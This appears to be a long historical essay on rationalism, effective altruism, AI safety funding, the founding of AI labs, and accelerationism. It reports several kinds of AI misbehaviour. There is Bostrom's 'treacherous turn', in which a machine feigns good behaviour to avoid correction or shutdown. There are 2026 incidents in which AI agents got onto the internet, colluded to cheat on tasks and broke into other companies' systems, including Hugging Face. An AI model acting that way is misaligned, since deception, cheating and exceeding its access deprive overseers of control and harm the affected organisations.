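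The argument has serious faults. Once the machine exists, punishing anyone cannot make it exist sooner, so the threat works only under unusual theories of how agents can influence one another without contact. People could also decide to ignore such threats, and a different superintelligence might punish the opposite behaviour. Yudkowsky insulted Roko, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. He later said he had never thought the argument was correct, and had objected to spreading an idea that its author believed would harm anyone who read it. The ban made the idea famous, and outsiders concluded that rationalists feared it, though few rationalists seem to have believed it.

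### From the Singularity Summit to the laboratories

Activity on LessWrong declined from about 2013, when many of its main writers started their own blogs or moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work together in person. By the site's own account, activity was lowest in 2016 and 2017. By then some of its members and ideas had already reached the AI companies.

From 2006 to 2012 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute organised conferences called Singularity Summits. The post *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists a talk by Demis Hassabis on combining neuroscience with machine learning as "a new approach to AGI", and one by Shane Legg on measuring intelligence. The two men were founding DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and needed money. According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky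 at the Summit, Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, and Thiel became their first backer.

Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) credits Hassabis with winning Thiel's interest by talking about chess. Both accounts can be true, since a founder who gets an introduction still has to win over the investor. Thiel was an unusually good person to meet because he was already funding Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also worried about AI, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

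Sam Altman, who founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others in 2015, has gone furthest in crediting Yudkowsky. In a tweet of February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Altman, Yudkowsky got him and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". If Altman is right, Yudkowsky helped to start two of the main competitors, although he wanted to prevent a careless race to AGI.

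The tweet is a founder's own testimony, but Altman had a motive for writing it, since Yudkowsky was publicly accusing companies like OpenAI of endangering everyone. Smoking Robot read it as a retort. Sam Alton's magazine article *The end is nigh* cites it as straightforward evidence of influence and doesn't mention the quarrel. Altman's earlier writing partly supports him. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. This shows that the warnings had reached him, though through Bostrom as well as Yudkowsky.

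Other causes are well documented. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, posted on LessWrong, describes Musk's bitterness after DeepMind turned down his offer and chose Google, and his anger when Google's Larry Page told him at a party that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people. Mallaby writes that DeepMind's Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis had worked on AI for computer games as a teenager and did not need a conference to inspire his ambition.

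Yudkowsky's introduction probably brought DeepMind's money forward by a year or two. After 2012, when the neural network AlexNet recognised images far better than its rivals, large companies competed to hire people like Legg and Hassabis anyway. The warnings may have had more effect on how the founders saw their companies. Hassabis made Google accept a safety oversight board as a condition of the sale, although the board achieved little. Some rationalists think this influence justifies the episode, because AGI could otherwise have come from a trading firm or a company that had never considered the danger.

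Rationalists also went to work for the laboratories. Paul Christiano, who had written on LessWrong for years, led alignment research at OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, to Anthropic. In *Rat Traps*, a critical history of rationalist writing, Han remarks that anyone who followed the blogs could almost watch the group that founded Anthropic come together.

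### The Zizians and other groups

In December 2025 nearly five hundred people filled a music hall in Berkeley for Secular Solstice, the rationalists' winter ceremony. The ceremony had a choir of twenty-eight, and somebody dimmed the chandeliers one at a time as the songs moved from the distant past towards the future. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, had invented the ceremony in 2011 for nineteen friends in a New York apartment. At the darkest point he told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." By then he thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than not.

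Duncan describes the evening as doing everything that religions do. That description is fair, but singing together is not evidence that a prediction is false. It might make the prediction harder to give up, because anyone who changed their mind would also risk losing the companionship.

Other gatherings did harm. The best account is *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) by Ozy Brennan, a member of the community who interviewed ten people connected to such groups. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have hurt nobody. At Leverage Research, staff who lived and socialised together tried to repair one another's minds in "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more. They first used "demons" as a metaphor for the way moods pass between people, but many came to believe in the occult, and the organisation broke into factions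 that fought with rituals. Former members of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, say its leader taught them that everybody outside the group was secretly selfish.

The Zizians, named after the blogger Ziz LaSota, were a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists who had fallen out with other rationalists. *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie 2025) recounts the violence. During a dispute over rent, one of the group stabbed their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot two of them, killing one. In January 2025 Lind was stabbed to death before he could testify, and prosecutors accuse a man who had read LaSota's blog but never met its author. A gunfight in Vermont that month killed a Border Patrol agent and a Zizian. The parents of another member had been found shot dead at home in Pennsylvania. The journalist Max Read writes of at least six murders, but "six deaths" is more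 accurate because two of the six were Zizians who died in fights.

Brennan's interviewees mostly disagreed with the view, common among scholars of such groups, that the beliefs are an excuse and the real means of control are threats or sleep deprivation. The Zizians held that a person should always escalate when threatened, and they had argued for this long before anyone was hurt. The idea has some logic, since nobody gains by threatening someone who is certain to fight back. But it protects people only if others know in advance that they will fight, and a landlord demanding rent is unlikely to know the Zizians' decision theory.

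Brennan blames a combination of two rationalist virtues. "Taking ideas seriously" means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency" means pursuing goals even when this breaks the rules. Conventional people can hold a mistaken theory safely because they never act on it. Brennan also found that the healthier groups had practical work, such as learning to program, while the worst spent their days discussing one another's psychology. The practical work may have helped, though people who are already coping may simply prefer it.

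Members have several replies. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Nobody has compared the rates, so this could be right. Yudkowsky has kept his distance from running the community, and in 2008 he wrote that people should refuse to do some things, such as murder, however good the argument seems. Most rationalists were appalled by the Zizians. Rationalists also do not all share one ideology. In a 2024 survey of readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, which Han calls the nearest thing to a census, 35 per cent identified as liberal, 30 per cent as social democratic and about 20 per cent as libertarian. The respondents were volunteers, and many may read the blog without belonging to the community.

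Brennan advises readers to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that one thing is so important that nothing else matters. Critics could use this advice against the argument for AI doom, but Brennan does not, and counts the early warnings about AI among the things rationalists got right.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky had given up on a technical solution by April 2022, when he announced that MIRI's new aim was to help humanity "die with dignity". TIME (2023) reported that he put the chance of extinction at 99 per cent. He began appearing on podcasts, and wrote an article calling for governments to agree to halt all development of powerful AI and to be ready to bomb data centres that broke the agreement.

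In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out MIRI's case separately that year, in five points:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level. In the game of Go, programs went from losing to every professional to beating the best of them in about a year.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
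3. It will very probably have the wrong goals.
4. Building one with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. Governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough.

The third point is the most disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems more than they design them, because training rewards good behaviour but doesn't let anyone choose the aims a system develops. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. The AI researcher Nora Belrose thinks such alien aims are extremely unlikely to arise in neural networks. Yudkowsky replies that a system trained to predict what nice people will say need not become nice. The comparison with evolution shows that training can go wrong in this way but not how often it will, since AI companies, unlike evolution, can inspect and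 retrain their systems.

The book became a bestseller, with praise from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The New Statesman (2025) reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky "is not, however, a serious person", which judges the author but does not address the five points. Clara Collier, who edits the rationalist-leaning magazine Asterisk, made a more useful criticism. She thought the argument still depended on AI improving very suddenly, as Yudkowsky had told Hanson it would, but that the book no longer properly defended this assumption.

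*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published on the book's first anniversary, cites incidents from that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, worked together to cheat on tasks and broke into another company's systems. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, which supports the third point. The incidents also fit Hanson's expectation that smaller failures would come first, because people found out what had happened and could investigate it.

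Rationalists now disagree most sharply about whether to work for AI companies. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, giving up shares he would have received two months later, and warned that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Within hours Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him and put the risk at more than one in ten within a decade, but did not resign. Careful people inside a laboratory might substantially reduce a risk of about one in ten, but if the risk is 99 per cent, as Yudkowsky estimates, they would mostly be helping to build the AI sooner.

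## Effective altruism and the funding of AI safety

The rationalists were making arguments about AI long before they had much money to act on them. Most of the money came through effective altruism (EA), whose first causes included fighting malaria and intestinal worms. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10 per cent of their income to the most effective charities they can find. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes their idea as treating charity "like a math problem". Ord and MacAskill built on the work of Peter Singer, who had argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond should also give up money to save a child far away.

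GiveWell produced many of the cost-effectiveness estimates that effective altruists use. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded it in 2007 to compare charities. It has recommended insecticide-treated mosquito nets for most of its history, and its estimates imply that roughly $5,000 spent on nets saves one life.

### From malaria to extinction

Two malaria charities are fairly easy to compare because they prevent the same thing. To compare malaria with AI, effective altruists multiply three quantities:

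- Scale: how much good it would do to solve 1 per cent of the problem.
- Tractability: how much of the problem people would solve if they increased the resources by 1 per cent.
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which one more dollar increases the resources.

The good that an extra dollar does can depend greatly on how neglected a field is. A million dollars adds 10 per cent to a field that gets $10 million a year, but only 0.01 per cent to one that gets $10 billion. In the early 2010s the world spent perhaps a few million dollars a year on AI safety.

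The scale of a problem depends on whose interests count. Singer had argued that distance makes no moral difference, and longtermists think the same about time. They regard improving the far future as a leading moral priority, mainly because so many people might live in it.

Nick Bostrom worked out what this implies in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth remains habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. A billion dollars' worth of nets saves about 200,000. If the same money spent on AI safety bought that reduction in risk, it would do 500 times as much good.

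In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad identified a serious problem with this kind of calculation. People who think extinction is likely this century usually give no reason why later centuries should be safe. If the risk is 10 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to last only about nine more centuries after this one. On Bostrom's assumptions those centuries contain nine billion lives, so the same reduction in risk saves about 90 of them, far fewer than nets would save. Longtermists reply that the danger is temporary and people will be much safer once they learn to manage AI and engineered diseases. But to get near Bostrom's total, the risk has to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there, and nobody has good evidence that it will.

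Other critics deny that failing to create happy people harms anyone. This removes future generations from the sum but leaves the eight billion people who would die in the catastrophe. If only those people count, a billion dollars of AI safety work still saves more lives in expectation than a billion dollars of nets, provided it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. Ord put the risk from AI over the next century at 1 in 10 in *The Precipice* (2020). Someone who accepts that figure can favor AI safety without longtermism if they believe a billion dollars would remove more than one part in 4,000 of the risk.

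That belief is the weakest part of the case, since nobody has measured what the money achieves. Effective altruists answer that refusing to estimate the effect amounts to treating it as zero, because the money then goes elsewhere. This is a fair reply to critics who say the effect might be small, but a poor one to those who say the money might increase the risk, because multiplying by 10¹⁶ would magnify the harm too.

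A more common objection in the 2010s was that superintelligence was too far away to worry about. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the reply that a better comparison would be moving everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. The survey is not neutral, since it sorts objections by the "type of mistaken thinking involved". But AI has advanced so fast since Ng made his comparison that few people would now use his argument.

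### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* was published by Oxford University Press in July 2014. LessWrong's readers already knew many of its arguments, but now an Oxford professor had set them out with definitions, diagrams and admissions of doubt. One of the book's most influential ideas was the "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad aims behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise change it or switch it off, and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. A good record in testing therefore proves little. The idea is logically sound, but it makes the fear hard to disprove, since a safe machine would have the same good record.

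That August, Elon Musk recommended the book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it too. In January 2015 AI researchers and worried outsiders met in Puerto Rico, and thousands of people, including Stephen Hawking, later signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Musk gave $10 million for such research. The book helped by giving scientists something they could cite without embarrassment, but concern also grew because neural networks had begun to work well and Google had just bought DeepMind.

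Karnofsky also changed his mind about the danger from AI during these years. In 2012 he posted a long criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute on LessWrong and advised people not to donate to it. By 2016, when he was in charge of a great deal of money, he was writing that he had underestimated the danger.

### Open Philanthropy and its grant to OpenAI

The money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with GiveWell that became Open Philanthropy. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) that it now works with many donors but still chooses causes that are "important, neglected, and tractable".

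In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the money mattered less to the funder than the partnership, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board and joint oversight of its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that studied only the risks. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

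Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement as a company that safety-minded people could support. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* reports a grant one eighth as large to Yudkowsky's institute, by then called MIRI, in October 2017.

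Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but outsiders can hardly tell. In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-seeking arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, so a grant of $10 million a year soon gave Open Philanthropy very little leverage. The grant may have done harm if the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit people and the company then sped up a dangerous race. It may also have supported alignment research that would otherwise have started later. Even well-informed people still disagree about whether the grant raised or lowered the risk, which illustrates the problem with the longtermist calculation.

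### Careers in laboratories and government

EA also supplied people to work on AI safety. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011, naming it after the number of working hours in a typical career. It first became known for suggesting that some graduates should take well-paid jobs and give the money away. Later it ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem and advised readers to do safety research, including at AI companies, or go into government.

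In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that MATS was training around 100 fellows at a time, several times a year, and accepting between 4 and 7 per cent of applicants. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. He also disclosed that his wife works at MATS.

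Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. *Politico* reported on this in 2023, and critics complained that a billionaire's foundation was shaping AI policy through staff in the offices that wrote it. Other foundations also paid for fellowships, but few had such strong views on the laws their fellows might help draft.

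### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried made more money than anyone else who followed the movement's early career advice. When he was a student at MIT, MacAskill suggested that he earn a lot of money and give it away. He went into trading and founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. In February 2022, FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund, aiming to give away at least $100 million that year to improve the long-term future. By September, the fund had committed about $160 million.

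FTX collapsed in November because Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm use billions of dollars of customers' money. The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Charities that had counted on the fund's grants did not receive them, and some that had already been paid had to give money back. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

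Critics blamed the movement's reasoning as well as Bankman-Fried himself. That March the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing this one. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would play and would keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so a person who cares only about expected value should never stop. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.2, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840.

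Few effective altruists would play Cowen's game, and MacAskill had written that people should not do serious harm in pursuit of a greater good. The evidence about Bankman-Fried's motives is contradictory. His answer to Cowen suggests he took the philosophy literally, but after the collapse he told a journalist that his talk about ethics had been partly a front.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days.

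Two of the four directors had links to EA. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Tasha McCauley was on the board of a British charity that ran several of the movement's main projects. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for the dismissal, and many newspapers described a conflict between people who feared AI and those who wanted to sell it.

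Toner gave a different account in a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had misinformed it about the company's safety procedures. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to get her removed from the board.

The case against Altman had mostly come from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified in 2025 that he had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not joined the board through EA, and within days he said publicly that he regretted his vote.

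In March 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI after Altman's return concluded that trust had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary and had an interest in ending the matter, but on safety the summary is consistent with Toner's account. EA helps explain how two of the directors got onto the board, and perhaps why they were willing to risk the company's value. But an ordinary board might also have acted on the complaints, which EA doesn't explain.

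### Anthropic's founders and their pledges

Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI by early 2021 and founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who had also backed DeepMind, led its first large funding round, in which Moskovitz also invested. FTX invested $500 million in 2022, and its bankruptcy managers later sold the shares for more than $1.3 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it.

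Anthropic has other ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and now works at the company. Her brother Dario and Jack Clark, both Anthropic founders, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

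The founders still distance themselves from effective altruism. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term, which she called "a bit of an outdated term". Given her marriage and her colleagues, this sounds evasive, though people can share a movement's methods without wanting its label. After FTX collapsed, the company also had a good commercial reason to avoid the label.

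In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all seven of Anthropic's founders would give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In October Anthropic repeated the promise in the documents for its stock market listing. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the most recent private share price. At the price when the shares went on sale in November, the pledges were worth $112 billion. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the company's documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom. Most of their shares are also locked up for up to a year.

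The founders would lose little power by giving the money away. Sataua explains that they together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a special share, and that each keeps a say in those votes as long as they hold 2 per cent of their original stake. However, a separate trust appoints most of the board.

### Effective altruism in 2026

Coefficient directed over $1 billion to its causes in 2025. Technical AI safety received $157 million of this, up from $46 million in 2024. In September 2026 Berger expected to give away $2 billion that year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He had once been sceptical of the AI work but now called the early bets "quite prescient". Smith points to Redwood Research, a safety group that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. After AI agents broke into the developer platform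 Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach.

Malaria remains one of the movement's largest causes. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced $4.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations over three years, with $2 billion of it reserved for malaria. Coefficient also invests in some AI safety companies, and will now give any shares it receives to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, so that it has no financial interest in the companies when it works on AI policy (Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026)).

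Money from Anthropic's staff raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it may go to the groups that check Anthropic's safety claims. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, but several other groups have no published policy. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, alleges that Coefficient does not fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer, the publication that reported this, is mainly funded by Coefficient, so journalism on the subject also depends partly on the same donors.

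Funding for AI safety also depends on the price of AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how safety groups would cope if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted put the chance of this at 10 per cent or more. Another suggested that money would matter less then, presumably because a crash would mean that AI was advancing more slowly.

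The name "effective altruism" has also become a political problem. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", using the name as an insult, as enthusiasts for faster AI development had done for years. Berger admits the label has "a lot of baggage". The attacks have not obviously worked, though. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

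### AI safety and AI ethics

Many researchers who worry about AI want no association with this movement. The field of AI ethics developed around harms that people could already measure. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time. AI ethics researchers ask whose interests a system serves, whereas safety researchers more often ask whether anyone can control it.

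*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how AI ethicists and safety researchers criticize each other. Ethicists argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Safety researchers argue that demands for justice are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The ethicists' complaint is stronger about attention than about money. If Moskovitz had not funded AI safety, effective altruism's own ranking of causes suggests that he would have bought more mosquito nets, not funded research on biased software. But politicians have limited time for AI, and the time they spend on superintelligence leaves less for facial recognition.

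Roytburg and Miller also measured the separation. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. If two camps of equal size mixed freely, the figure would be about half. Five per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two camps. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7 per cent.

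The separation is real but may be less complete than the main figure suggests. By the same keyword method, 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers had written something that touched on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also see a sign of common ground in the broad support for the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors criticised the letter within days for dwelling on imagined future minds and ignoring the companies already exploiting workers and data.

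## Accelerationism from Warwick to Silicon Valley

Other critics of the 2023 pause letter objected to the pause itself. Many were investors and programmers in Silicon Valley who called themselves accelerationists. A novelist, several Marxists and some neo-Nazis had used the word before them.

In Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), members of a starship's crew rule a distant planet as Hindu gods. Their technology can move a dying person's mind into a new body, but they keep it from the descendants of the ship's passengers. The Accelerationists want to share it. In a Guardian essay, Andy Beckett describes them as revolutionaries who hope to take their society "to a higher level".

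The critic Benjamin Noys later applied the word to a tendency in philosophy that he disliked. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a New Yorker article, dates this to 2008, while *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in Radical Philosophy, dates it to a 2010 book. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), Noys writes that he coined the term and does not mention Zelazny, so the novel may not have influenced his choice of word.

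Accelerationism began in France. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked what revolutionaries should do about the world market. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from it, but Deleuze and Guattari wondered about doing the opposite. They thought capitalism loosens people's ties to village, church and trade, and that "perhaps" it had not loosened them enough. Borrowing from Nietzsche, they suggested trying to "accelerate the process".

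The English philosopher Nick Land turned this hesitant passage into a doctrine. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* finds an even earlier version in an 1848 speech by Marx, who supported free trade because it "hastens the social revolution". Unlike Marx, who tolerated the market for the sake of what would replace it, Land wanted the market to expand without ever being replaced.

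### Nick Land at Warwick

Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* describes a talk in which he considered the Black Death from the rats' point of view. An older professor asked how this fitted into human experience. Land replied that human experience was worth studying, but no more than that of sea slugs.

His colleague Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, and Land led it after she left academia. According to Spike Art Magazine, its circle included the critic Mark Fisher and the musician Steve Goodman, and the group explored philosophy, jungle music and the occult, and eventually took a lot of amphetamines. Land's best-known text from these years is *Meltdown*, a talk he gave at a Warwick conference in 1994. In it, he announced that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the Earth and that "Nothing human makes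 it out of the near-future."

Land's argument is about feedback. The governor on a steam engine keeps its speed steady, but Land was interested in loops that amplify change. Companies spend their profits on better machines, the machines bring in more profit, and competition forces other companies to do the same. In Land's account, this process is unplanned and can't be stopped. Markets also try things out and drop whatever fails, which he treated as a kind of intelligence. As machines do more of the work and make more of the decisions, the process depends less on people, until they are only its "temporary host". On this view, capitalism is the AI and has been assembling itself for five centuries, so there is no need to worry about one escaping from a laboratory.

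Land told this story in the language of science fiction. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute manipulates a group of criminals into freeing it from limits that the Turing police enforce. "Meltdown" borrows names from the novel for its "Turing cops", a virus called Kuang and a process called "wintermutation", which puts Gibson's influence beyond doubt. It also has an AI restrained by Asimov's Laws. In the *Terminator* films, a machine sends killers back through time to secure its own victory, and in 1993 Land called capitalism "an invasion from the future". *Editors Intro Fanged Noumena* (2015), the introduction to Land's collected writings, lists *Terminator* among his materials. The word "singularity" is weaker evidence of science fiction's influence. Vernor Vinge had presented his essay on the singularity a year before "Meltdown", but Deleuze also used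 the word as a technical term.

The first part of the argument is reasonable, since investment does lead to more investment and no company can easily stop alone. Most of the rest is assertion. Self-reinforcing processes usually run into a shortage of something, such as energy or customers, and Land doesn't explain why this one should be different. A market can also adapt without wanting anything, as a forest does. Carrigan (2021) quotes a summary of Land in which capital guides all history towards its own emergence, "a bit like Skynet". This is hindsight, since whatever wins can look as though everything was leading up to it.

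Land also protects the theory from counterexamples by definition, writing that anything able to keep speeding society up must "by essence, be capital". If a socialist government doubled the pace of invention, he would have to call it capitalist. When people want time to think, he answers that they are already too late, which doesn't show whether they are wrong. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani objects that such a position is immune to reasons.

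"Meltdown" contains something close to a forecast. Land lists thresholds in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later one is half as long. The sum 256 + 128 + 64 + ... stays below 512, so any later threshold would fall before 2012. Land attaches no event to any of these dates where he lists them, and the gaps are exact powers of two, so he probably chose the pattern first and calculated the years from it.

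By 1998 Land had suffered a breakdown and left academia. He moved to Shanghai, and his 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment" attacked democracy as a system for taking resources from productive people. He still had a low opinion of humanity, but where he had once written in favour of "feminist violence", he now wanted authoritarian city-states ruled by computers.

### The socialist version

Others from Warwick moved left, including Fisher, who came to argue that people should use technology to build a fairer society. In 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argued that capitalism moves fast but always in the same direction, and wastes its inventiveness on slightly better gadgets. They wanted socialists to take over the technology and develop it further with planning and computer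 models, and they cited Chile's Project Cybersyn as an early attempt. They criticized "folk politics", meaning protest camps, local food and other efforts that stay small. Their 2015 book, *Inventing the Future*, demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the work ethic.

They took at least one idea, "hyperstition", directly from the Warwick unit. A hyperstition is a fiction that helps to make itself true. For example, a confident prediction of a boom can attract the investment that causes one. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops*, an article on accelerationist uses of fiction, notes that Williams names the unit as the source.

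The British journalist Aaron Bastani took up the theme in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), drawing on Marx's Fragment on Machines. He expected solar power, robots, gene editing and asteroid mining to push the cost of producing one more of almost anything towards zero. Companies cannot make money from goods that are free, so he thought capitalism would have to create artificial shortages or give way. In the meantime, he recommended free public services, workers' cooperatives and publicly owned banks.

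Low costs do not guarantee low prices, though. A company with a patent can charge $100 for a pill that costs $1 to make, and cheaper production then raises its profits. Bastani recognizes this, so his argument depends only partly on technology and ultimately on people voting for public ownership.

Other socialists doubted the technology too. Jasper Bernes argued in 2013 that revolutionaries could not simply take over the world's ports and supply chains, because companies had built them to play workers in one country off against workers in another. Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), denied that robots were causing the shortage of good jobs. Productivity had been growing more slowly than in the post-war decades, whereas a wave of automation should have made it grow faster. Better AI may have made his figures out of date, but it does not affect his argument that a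 society could share out necessary work and guarantee everyone food and housing without waiting for full automation.

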